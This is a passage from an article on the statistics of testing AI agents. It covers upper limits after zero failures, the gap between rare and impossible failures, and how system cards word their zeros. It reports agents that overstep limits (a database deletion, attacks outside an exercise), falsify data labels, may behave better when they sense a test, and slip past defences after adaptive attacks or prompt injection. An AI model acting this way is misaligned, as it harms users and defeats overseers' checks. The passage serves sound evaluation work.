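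|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

Only the first two rows come from measurements. The straight line has some theoretical support, since the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three known distributions, one of which, the Gumbel, produces such a line. But it is still an assumption that a given set of queries follows the Gumbel distribution and that ten points are far enough into the tail to show it.

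Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of about a factor of 250 and underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

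They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions as its standing instructions varied. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that an answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real tools.

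For an agent, each scenario takes the place of a query, and the first step becomes the main obstacle. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular short output directly from the model. An agent can reach the same failure through countless sequences of actions, so the developer has to estimate each scenario's failure probability from repeated runs. Measuring a rate near 0.1% takes thousands of runs, and 3,000 runs in each of 1,000 scenarios would total three million. The developer can avoid some of these runs by stopping early in scenarios that are clearly not among the ten worst. Importance sampling could also help, but Jones and colleagues only suggest it for future work.

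The method can't be used if no scenario ever fails, because a measured probability of zero has no usable score. When Jones and colleagues measured probabilities by sampling, they took 100 outputs per query, but increased this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. A developer who sees no failures needs to do more runs or measure a near miss, such as an agent drafting a payment to the wrong recipient and then correcting it. Using near misses also assumes that they become more likely in the same scenarios as real failures do.

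The method also assumes that test queries come from the same population as queries in actual use. Jones and colleagues deliberately kept the two the same and didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. They also didn't extrapolate beyond a thousand times the number of test queries or attach uncertainty intervals to their forecasts. A forecast of one failure in a million runs is therefore a different kind of claim from a 95% upper limit, and a report that contains both should label them separately.

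## Why a test without failures cannot show that a failure is impossible

Suppose the developer extends the payment test to 3,000 different scenarios, runs each one once, and still finds no wrong payment. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.1%. No number of such runs could establish that "the agent cannot pay the wrong recipient", though a sales brochure may describe the result that way.

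### Four claims about one result

| Claim | What it says about payments | What it needs besides the count |
|---|---|---|
| Not observed | The scorer recorded no wrong payment in 3,000 runs | Nothing |
| Rare under test conditions | The agent pays a wrong recipient in at most 0.1% of runs like these | Independent runs and a scorer that catches the failures |
| Rare in deployment | The agent pays a wrong recipient in at most 0.1% of customers' payments | Reasons to think that customers' invoices and systems resemble those in the test, and that the agent is still the same |
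| Impossible | Nothing the agent might meet or do can lead to a wrong payment | A reason why no such case exists |

Anyone who claims that a failure is impossible also has to specify the environment. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. For example, an agent can't pay the wrong supplier at a company that has only one, but it may well do so at a company with 500.

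An impossible failure also differs from a very rare one, because a rare failure will eventually happen if people use the system enough. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, express the difference in a formula. Let P be the probability that the program cannot fail, and p its failure rate if it can. Then

chance of no failure in T runs = P + (1 − P) × (1 − p)ᵀ

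Suppose there is a 50% probability that wrong payments are impossible, and that otherwise the agent makes one wrong payment in every 10,000. The chance of no wrong payment is 95% over the next 1,000 payments but only 50% over the next 100,000. As the number of payments grows, this chance falls toward the 50% probability that wrong payments are impossible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives a similar limit from worst-case assumptions. As the required number of future successes grows, the lowest justifiable probability of achieving them falls to the probability that the software has no faults.

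### The argument and what each premise rules out

The argument against concluding that a failure is impossible has three premises:

1. An agent with any failure rate between 0% and 100% has some chance of completing the test without a failure.
2. The test contains only some of the situations that the agent could face.
3. The agent and its surroundings change after the test.

If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p below 1, this chance shrinks with more runs but never reaches zero, so a test without failures cannot show that a failure is impossible. The developer can still use the test to calculate an upper limit on p, and if the runs were a random sample of customers' payments, that limit would apply to deployment too.

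How much incomplete coverage matters depends on how the developer chose the scenarios. If they were a random sample of future payments, anything the test missed would probably be rare. Suppose 1% of payments had a feature that always made the agent fail. The chance that 3,000 random payments would include none with that feature is less than one in a trillion. But developers usually write the scenarios themselves and, as with the scanned invoices, can leave out something that is common in a customer's payments. Unless they have a reason to rule this out, they also can't conclude that failures are rare in deployment.

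Even a perfect test can't show that a failure will be rare or impossible after something changes. The provider might update the model, or a customer might take on a supplier whose name resembles another's. Retesting after each change can again support the claim that the failure is rare, but it can't show that the failure is impossible, because it doesn't cover the next change. Wang and colleagues retest in their replications, and call it a *regression* when a new model causes harm in a scenario where earlier models caused none.

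A system that behaves differently under test than in use breaks the inference from test to deployment, however many runs the test contains.

### How far clean runs can raise the probability

A Bayesian analysis can assign a probability to "impossible", but the result depends on the alternative. Suppose the developer starts with a 50% probability that wrong payments are impossible, and otherwise expects a failure rate of 0.1%. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the probability that they are impossible is

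0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) = 95%

If the alternative is a failure rate of one in a million, the answer is still about 50%, because an agent with that rate would almost certainly have passed the test too.

The probability reaches 100% only if the developer started at 100%. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against starting there. Under what he called *Cromwell's rule*, only statements that are logically false or true should have probabilities of 0 or 1. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A developer who gives wrong payments a probability of zero can't learn from evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies that prior probability by the strength of the evidence, which leaves it at zero.

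More runs may not help if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose the developer considers three explanations before the test:

| Explanation (invented data) | Before the test | After 3,000 runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments are impossible | 50% | 83% |
| Each run has its own 1% chance of failure | 40% | Almost 0% |
| All runs succeed or fail together, with a 1% chance of failure | 10% | 17% |

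The last explanation might be true if every run used the same version of the bank's software. It gives a clean test a 99% probability whether there are 30 runs or 30,000, so further clean runs can't count against it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the general point that successful runs increase confidence both in a faultless system and in more pessimistic explanations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, therefore include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation. They apply this method to a nuclear plant's protection system and conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

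### What happened to 51 scenarios without harm

In 51 of the 108 replications in the main ROGUE-AI experiment, none of the five models caused harm. Each of these had between 15 and 30 runs in total, which puts the upper limit on its harm rate at 11% to 20%. Since each replication came from a report of real or demonstrated harm, Wang and colleagues investigated why the harm had not recurred. They had AI agents read the transcripts and judge whether the model or the replication had prevented it.

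In 51 replications, the model seemed to be the reason no harm occurred. Older and weaker models attempted the same replications without any changes and caused harm in 23 of them. One of these replications recreates an incident in which an agent sent about $441,000 in cryptocurrency after confusing two units. GPT-5.6-luna didn't repeat the mistake in any of 60 reruns, but Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did.

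Where the replication itself seemed to be the reason no harm had occurred, an AI agent changed it and the models tried again. This produced harm in another 16 replications. Three needed more turns because the harm came at the end of a long chain of steps, and eight needed a detail of the original product. In some incidents, for example, the product displayed images in the agent's reply, which sent private data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. The controls received the same changes. In five of the changed replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its runs with the hazard but in none of 100 control runs, so the changes hadn't made harm unavoidable.

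The remaining 12 never produced harm. For seven of them, the report described the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the replication may have lacked the context needed to reproduce the harm.

The 39 results (76% of the 51) are still correct, because the five models caused no harm in those runs and the upper limits still apply to them under those conditions. The 23 replications in which another model caused harm make the original result more convincing, if anything, because they show that the harm was reachable, as a positive control does. They don't show that the original five models would ever cause it. The 76% also doesn't estimate how often a clean test hides a failure, since the follow-up kept trying new models and changes until something caused harm or no permitted change was left.

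There is direct evidence for some of the original models, though. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had caused no harm in a replication of data theft from the workspace app Notion, but it did cause harm when the replication included the missing product detail. Wang and colleagues also reran eight published injection attacks from this group, and between zero and four of them succeeded against each of the five models. At least one current model therefore caused harm in four scenarios where it had previously caused none.

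Many of the 51 scenarios probably gave the agent little opportunity to do harm. Wang and colleagues also ran an inexpensive model that was told to obey everything it read, and flagged the scenarios in which even this model did not cause the harm. They flagged 44 of the 51, but only 6 of 55 scenarios in which the main models had caused harm.

### Testing every case

The argument doesn't apply when a tester can try every case. Suppose the outcome of a payment depends only on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list and whether the user has confirmed. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, which a computer could run in about 12 days at one second each. If none failed, the tester would know that none can fail, without needing a confidence interval.

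This works only under four conditions:

- The list of conditions is complete. Anything else that affects the outcome, such as an earlier message, at least doubles the number of cases.
- The system is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same case. If the agent fails 1% of the time in one case, a single run of that case will miss the failure 99% of the time.
- The scorer catches every failure.
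- The system in use is identical to the one in the test.

Agents built on language models usually don't meet the first two conditions. Their results can vary even at temperature zero, and much of their input is free text. There are 27¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 lower-case letters and spaces, a number with 144 digits.

Even a simple machine can have too many possible inputs to test. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers and so has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. A tester can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concludes that testing can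 be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", and that a convincing demonstration has to take the structure of the mechanism into account.

His conclusion has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on this remark, points out that a tester can sometimes divide the inputs into *equivalence classes*, prove that the program is correct for every member of a class if it is correct for one, and then test one member of each. For example, if a program only checks whether an amount is above $1,000, a tester can see from the code that the program treats $1,001 and $5,000 alike. A language model that reads free text may respond differently to two phrasings of the same request, and no comparable proof is available for it. Exhaustive testing is therefore more useful for small pieces of ordinary code around the agent, such as a check that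 approves or blocks payments.

### When "practically impossible" is enough

Few customers need a failure to be impossible. A company that pays 50,000 invoices a year might be satisfied with less than one expected wrong payment in ten years, which is a failure rate below 1 in 500,000. The developer can calculate that establishing this rate would take about 1.5 million independent runs without a failure. If the developer only says that a failure is "practically impossible", nobody can check whether the test supports the claim.

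Even this standard may be weaker than the company thinks. At a rate of exactly 1 in 500,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one wrong payment in ten years. The tolerable rate depends on how many times people will use the system, as three examples from Bertolino and Strigini show:

| System | Uses over its lifetime | Chance of at least one failure if the rate is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system of a nuclear plant | 60 | 0.0006% |
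| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 30% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | Almost 100% |

US aviation rules said that catastrophic equipment failures should be "not anticipated to occur" during the life of all aircraft of one type. If this means that the chance of any such failure must be below 10%, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million is still too high. Bertolino and Strigini suggest that for systems with so many uses, it may be more worthwhile to estimate the probability that no dangerous defect exists. If that probability is 90%, the chance of a catastrophic failure stays at or below 10% for any number of flights.

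### What knowledge of the design can add

Someone who understands a system may have good reason to think a failure is very unlikely before running any test. The British nuclear plant Sizewell B has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a system "possibly perfect" and think regulators might accept a claim of high confidence that it is perfect, but not a claim of certainty.

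This makes it possible to combine two safeguards without assuming that their failures are independent:

1. A harmful failure requires both systems to fail on the same demand.
2. The simple system can fail only if it has a fault.
3. Whether it has a fault was settled when somebody built it, and doesn't depend on which demand comes up.
4. The probability of a harmful failure is therefore at most the complex system's failure rate times the probability that the simple system has a fault.

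Suppose the office agent attempts a wrong payment in at most 0.1% of runs, and there is a 1% probability that a simple payment check has any fault that could let one through. The probability that a wrong payment gets through in a given run is then at most 1 in 100,000. This figure averages over a 99% probability that the check always works and a 1% probability that wrong payments get through as often as once in 1,000 runs. Littlewood and Rushby also warn that an assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers may be linked, in which case multiplying the best estimates can give too low a figure.

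The 3,000 clean runs contribute little to that 1%, which has to come mainly from the check's simplicity, a specification that captures what matters, and a proof that the code meets it. Bertolino and Strigini consider a probability of perfection above 90% plausible when the program is extremely simple and thoroughly checked, or when the claim covers only a narrow kind of failure that a formal proof or similarly rigorous checks exclude. A language model with billions of parameters is not simple, and no such proof covers its choice of payments, so a low prior for an agent has to rest on the ordinary code around the model. Even then, the percentage should reflect how often similar programs turned out to have no faults, and in 1998 Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics.

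Confidence in a design can also be badly misplaced. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. A single realistic test would have exposed it, so a few realistic runs are worthwhile even when the argument that a design is safe seems strong.

### What can support a claim of impossibility

After the deletion of Lemkin's database, Replit's chief executive said that it should never be possible. Testing the agent more thoroughly could not have achieved that. A developer has to arrange the system so that the harmful action can't happen whatever the model chooses. There are several ways to do this, but each leaves an assumption:

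| Measure | What it can rule out | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool or credential | Changes to a database that the agent has no means of altering | The agent has no other route to the database |
| Enforce a rule in code | Payments to anyone who isn't on an approved list | Every payment passes through the code, and the list is correct |
| Verify the code formally | Any violation of the specification by the code | The specification is right, and the computer and other programs behave as the proof assumes |

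The simplest way to make a failure impossible is to withhold the access it requires. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent can't use. But other routes to the same failure can be easy to overlook. In one of their scenarios, a check blocked the entry of a saved password on a website that the user hadn't named. In a variant, the page had a button that reused the existing login, so the password wasn't needed, and GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in 1 of 3 runs.

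A rule in code can prevent failures only in the services that call it. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration banking agent that needed verified authorization before it read or changed sensitive customers' data. The agent already had a check for deposit accounts, which ran on the server, always gave the same answer for the same input, and had passed its tests. But the services for loans, brokerage and client records came later and never called it. Across 72 test prompts, the violation rate was 8%. A more defensive prompt reduced it to 6%, and a shared rule in code reduced it to 0%.

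The new rule assumes that the risk labels and the list of tools are complete. In the excerpt Microsoft published, a record without a risk label counts as standard, and the rule for reading data applies only to tools on a list. If someone forgets to label a record or list a tool, the rule won't protect that data.

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Unlike a test, it covers every case the specification describes. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a verified program can still go wrong if the specification is mistaken or assumes something false, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. A proof that the office agent's payment code pays only approved accounts wouldn't help if a clerk had approved a fraudster's account. Bertolino and Strigini add that a proof concerns an abstract program, while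 the customer depends on a physical computer.

### Defences with zero failures in their own tests

A defence can also have no failures in its tests without any such reason for the result. In a second problem with Microsoft's agent, people pressured it by claiming authority they hadn't proved. No data field distinguished these requests from legitimate ones, so a fixed rule couldn't block them. Microsoft tried a stricter prompt and a classifier, a model that judges each request. Both had a 0% violation rate on a set of 120 cases. Even if all 120 had tested for this problem, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be 2.5%, and a new form of pressure could still get past either defence. The agent also mishandled 47% of permissible cases with the stricter prompt, compared with 27% with the classifier and 27% before either change.

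The shared rule for authorization also scored 0%, but on only 72 prompts, so its test result alone is slightly weaker evidence than the classifier's. The rule still deserves more trust, because anyone can read the code and see why it blocks a labelled record from a listed tool.

Wang and colleagues show that a defence with no failures in one test can fail when an attacker adapts to it. *Data-flow tracking* records where data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. With this defence, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each caused harm in none of 27 runs. When the researchers changed the scenarios to get around the defence, Gemini caused harm in 2 of 12 runs and DeepSeek in 1 of 12. Another defence, asking a simulated user to confirm each action, also had no failures in 27 runs with each of the five models, but the researchers didn't test attempts to get around it.

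Checks that run in code can have the same weakness if they recognise only one form of the harmful action. In another scenario, a check blocked pages on a website's list of pages for automated visitors to avoid. When the researchers moved the blocked data to a page that wasn't on the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs.

No harm occurred in 16 runs with the fingerprint check on tool descriptions, and that count alone gives an upper limit of 17% on the rate of harm. The way the check works can support a stronger claim. Any change to a description almost certainly changes its fingerprint, so the check blocks even altered descriptions that nobody has tested. If every call goes through the check, a developer can therefore claim that the agent won't use a tool whose description has changed since the user approved it. This claim doesn't cover a tool whose code has changed but whose description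 hasn't.

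## What published agent evaluations report, and a complete report worked through

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks and how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains results on one model from OpenAI, AISI, and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception and sabotage. The three organisations differ considerably in how much they report.

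### Four results about GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra used applications for email, project management, sales and similar work. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI counted seven kinds of bad outcome, including unauthorized transactions and destructive actions.

OpenAI also took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one while another language model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan.

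AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra failed if it attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to a public software project. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels.

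| | Workplace tests (OpenAI) | Simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | Attacks outside the exercise (AISI) | False labels (Apollo Research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Ambiguous instructions, similar items, complex permissions | None in particular | Hard challenge with internet access apparently left on | Data that affects the treatment of AI models |
| Trial unit | Not stated | Task | Sample | Run |
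| Failures | Percentages only | 34 at level 3 or higher | 60, or 2 with a stricter prompt | 17 |
| Trials | Not stated | 54,218 | 499, or 500 with the stricter prompt | 10,000 |
| Repeats per scenario | Not stated | One per task | Not stated | All runs used one simulated task |
| Interval | None | None in the text | None | None |
| Stated limits on coverage | Deliberately difficult cases | Internal use differs from customers' use | Few kinds of behaviour, all simulated | Three days of testing, frequent awareness of the test |
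| Wording of a zero | "0.0%" | No level-4 flag for either model | "No instances" of sabotage, in a separate test | No false labels in 20,000 control runs |

The text gives counts for all but the workplace tests, so readers can work out intervals for the other three themselves. Astra's 34 flags are 0.063% of the tasks, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.045% to 0.088%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags on the same tasks, or 0.135%, with an interval from 0.107% to 0.169%. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

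Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra might have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned the possibility. Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

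AISI's counts are useful because it also reports the test conditions. When the prompt didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 12.0% of samples (interval 9.5% to 15.2%). When the prompt ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate was 0.4% (0.1% to 1.4%). These intervals assume the samples are independent and would be wider if the samples came from only a few challenges. On 28 September, AISI added that in its simulations Astra makes such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

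Apollo's large run counts can easily mislead. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of its baseline runs, compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in the 20,000 control runs, where the prompt included an explanation of how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015% for those control runs, but the limit applies only to that task with that explanation in the prompt. Apollo also warns against reading much into the low rates, because 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason, included a statement that it was being tested.

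### Percentages without counts

OpenAI ran the workplace tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. Customers get the policy by default. Astra's rates were:

| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% |
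| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Security weakening | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any of these | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The separate rows are useful because someone who wants an agent to buy things can see that the relevant rate is 6.8% or 4.3%, instead of relying on the overall figure. But the rows group results by outcome, so they don't show which feature of a task led to the problem.

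The missing counts matter most for the small numbers. OpenAI says the policy reduced Astra's overall rate further, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Even with 10,000 independent runs of each setup, chance could plausibly produce a difference that large.

Readers can infer a little about the number of runs from the rounded rates. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.2% of its runs, and a single failure can round to 0.2% only if there were at least 400 runs. If Astra also had 400 runs and no failures in that row, the 95% upper limit is 0.75%. If there were more than 2,000 runs, "0.0%" could include a failure, because one in 2,001 also rounds to 0.0%.

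The service disruption row shows that a score of zero does little to rule out failures. Astra scored 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it, so at least one run disrupted a service in the setup that customers use by default. With a few hundred runs of each setup, chance alone could explain the difference, so the policy may not have made Astra worse.

In the same card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests of harmful chat requests, so it could have reported intervals for the agent results too without a new method.

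### How developers word a zero

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the system card to seven points, one of which is that Astra is "significantly less likely to perform misaligned and potentially destructive actions" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages behind that statement are only in the card. For the simulated coding tasks, the overview reports more than 54,000 tasks and a drop of roughly half in serious flags, but leaves out the counts, 34 and 73.

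OpenAI is more careful about zeros in the card itself. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the card's limitations to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. This applies, for example, to a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut beside very hard cybersecurity problems. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a positive control because its attacks show that a model could find and use the shortcut. OpenAI says Astra's zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings, and notes that the test covers only two planted services.

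In another test, OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board full of requests to do improper things, such as disclosing private data. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, which roughly measures how many runs were exposed to the requests. Sol followed the requests in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Because Astra nearly always found the board, its zero can't be a result of never seeing the requests.

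A zero may also describe a whole product rather than the model alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but only with Auto Mode, a feature that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts.

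The figure for Astra after 15 attempts is 8.5%, also from Gray Swan. OpenAI's figure comes from 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. The two rates are comparable only if Anthropic's test used the same attacks and the same rules for counting a success, so they don't by themselves establish that Astra is four times as easy to attack.

The heading above a result affects what readers think it covers. The "agentic safety" section of Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 lists tests of malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence operations, and prompt injection. All of these involve someone who intends harm, so a reader who thinks the heading includes accidents such as the Replit deletion would draw too broad a conclusion.

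In its work on models that cheat in cybersecurity tests, AISI reviews transcripts by hand and says that "to the best of our knowledge" no model cheated undetected in the results it publishes. This wording is modest because it makes the claim depend on the reviewers. The claim would be stronger if AISI also reported how many transcripts they read and what share of deliberately planted cheating they found.

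These examples come from a handful of documents and don't show what is usual. The nearest thing to a survey is a preliminary review by Kaur of nine public documents from AI developers. Kaur found only one outcome for which a developer gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. None of the nine documents described how much related trials resembled each other, which readers need to know to adjust an interval for clustering. Kaur intends to publish the full audit separately, so for now this is a rough count. The review also predates the Astra card, in which three of the four results in the first table have both numbers.

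### What official guidance asks for

The guidance closest to this subject, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft, as far as public references show. It is voluntary and covers automated tests of language models and agents. NIST, the US standards agency, used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to request comments on the draft by 31 March 2026. An international guide from July 2026 still linked to the January draft.

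According to Princeton University's comments, the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and says testers should qualify their claims.

The Princeton researchers want it to go further for agents. They would require repeated runs and have testers report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. Testers would also state with each claim whether a person checks the agent's work, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough when someone reviews each result, but not when it acts alone. These additions are sensible, but they still don't include an upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures.

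*Best Practice*, the international guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes agentic evaluations, the interpretation of results, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. So it doesn't cover most of what a report on agent failures has to explain. It still has some useful advice for testers, which is to define what they measure before they begin, name what they exclude, record every change to the test procedure, and compare an automated scorer with human judgements on a representative sample.

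In a footnote, the International Network also summarises a requirement from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under Appendix 3 of the code's chapter on safety and security, model evaluations have to demonstrate three properties:

- *Internal validity* means that the result reflects what the tester meant to measure. For the office agent, a matched control would help to show that similar file names, and no fault in the test, caused the failures.
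- *External validity* means that the result carries over from the test to real use, which depends on how closely the scenarios resemble customers' work.
- *Reproducibility* means that someone else who repeats the test gets a consistent result, so they need the version, the settings and the number of runs.

The practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 deal with individual incidents. According to Eurasia Review, the agencies recommend notifying the people affected, preserving evidence, sharing suitable information about the incident, and checking that containment works before resuming. The article's author also proposes a standard record, which is not part of the agencies' guidance. It would contain the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond them, the evidence, how someone detected and stopped the action, its effects on others, and the conditions for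 starting again. The author would also separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended.

A record like this would help developers repair an agent, but it contains only failures, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from it. Whoever keeps the record should also specify whether they are counting failed runs or individual actions. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 failed runs out of 122. Dividing 19 by 122, instead of 10 by 122, would nearly double the apparent failure rate.

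### The office agent's report

The report on the office agent begins with facts that apply to every row. In this invented case, the developer tested version 3 with all its tools over ten days in September, after changing two earlier versions because of failures. Each trial was one run, which started with new accounts and an empty environment. No run reached the limit of 50 turns. An automated check of files, payment records and sent mail determined whether each run had failed. Before the first run, the developer wrote down the four hazards, defined failure for each, and decided to give 95% upper limits for all rows.

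| Hazard (invented data) | Scenarios | Runs | Exposed runs | Failures / runs counted | Scenarios with a failure | Upper limit, independent runs | Upper limit, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 200 | 1,000 | 940 | 2 / 1,000 (0.2%) | 2 | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| Wrong target | 40 | 200 | 196 | 16 / 200 (8.0%) | 9 | 11.9% | 13% |
| Action without confirmation | 148 | 740 | 702 | 2 / 740 (0.27%) | 2 | 0.85% | 1.4% |
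| Payment to a wrong recipient | 4 | 60 | 45 | 0 / 51 (0%) | 0 | 5.7% | 15% |

Each limit is the top of a one-sided 95% interval that starts at 0%. The payment row leaves out the nine runs in which the login page failed and keeps the six in which the agent stopped to query the recipient.

Calculating the last column requires a value for the intraclass correlation ρ, which the developer can estimate from the wrong-target row. Of that row's 40 scenarios, 31 had no failures, five had one, two had two, one had three and one had four. These counts give an estimate of about 0.3, which the developer also uses for the other rows when calculating the limits with the beta-binomial model.

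Kaur asks for both kinds of limit. Both are worth showing because anyone can check the first from the counts alone, while the second is usually more realistic but depends on the assumed correlation. The two limits are close for wrong targets, because that row has 40 scenarios and plenty of failures. The second is almost three times the first for payments, because the 51 runs repeat only four invoices.

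The rest of the report covers the scorer, the gaps and the claims. The developer planted 20 failures for each hazard by having a script carry out the harmful action.

| Hazard (invented data) | Planted failures caught | Conditions not tested | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 20 of 20 | Instructions inside images; attackers who adapt to the agent | The agent obeyed hidden instructions in 2 of 1,000 runs and leaked customer data both times. In similar scenarios, the rate could be as high as 1.0%. |
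| Wrong target | 20 of 20 | Folders shared between companies | The agent changed the wrong item in 16 of 200 runs, spread over 9 of 40 scenarios. In similar scenarios, the rate could be as high as 13%. |
| Action without confirmation | 18 of 20 | Approvals given by telephone | The scorer recorded 2 missing approvals in 740 runs. The limit of 1.4% is too low if the scorer misses real failures as it missed two planted ones. |
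| Payment to a wrong recipient | 20 of 20 | Scanned invoices; foreign currencies; long conversations | The agent paid no wrong recipient in 51 runs of four scenarios. In similar scenarios, the rate could be as high as 15%. |

A developer could add the counts by severity as further columns. Here the claims already mention the two leaks of customer data.

The table also helps to plan the next round of work. Someone can now examine and repair nine wrong-target scenarios. The payment row mainly needs new invoices, and the scorer needs repair before anyone relies on the confirmation row.

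### Three ways to word the payment result

A sales page might say:

> In 2,000 rigorous test runs, the agent made no payment errors. You can trust it to pay the right supplier.

Only 60 of the 2,000 runs involved the payment hazard, and the developer dropped nine of those. "Payment errors" would also include paying late, paying twice or paying the wrong amount, which nobody tested. The second sentence generalizes from four test invoices to every customer's suppliers without giving a reason.

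A more careful writer might put "0% wrong payments (n = 51)". This is true, but most readers will remember only the zero. They would need to know the rule of three to get from 51 to an upper limit of about 6%, and they couldn't learn from the phrase that there were only four scenarios.

A sound version is:

> In 51 valid runs of four invoice scenarios, the agent paid no wrong recipient, and in six runs it asked the user before paying. The rate of wrong payments in similar scenarios could still be as high as 15% (95% upper limit, allowing for repeated runs of the same scenarios). The tests included no scanned invoices, foreign currencies or long conversations.

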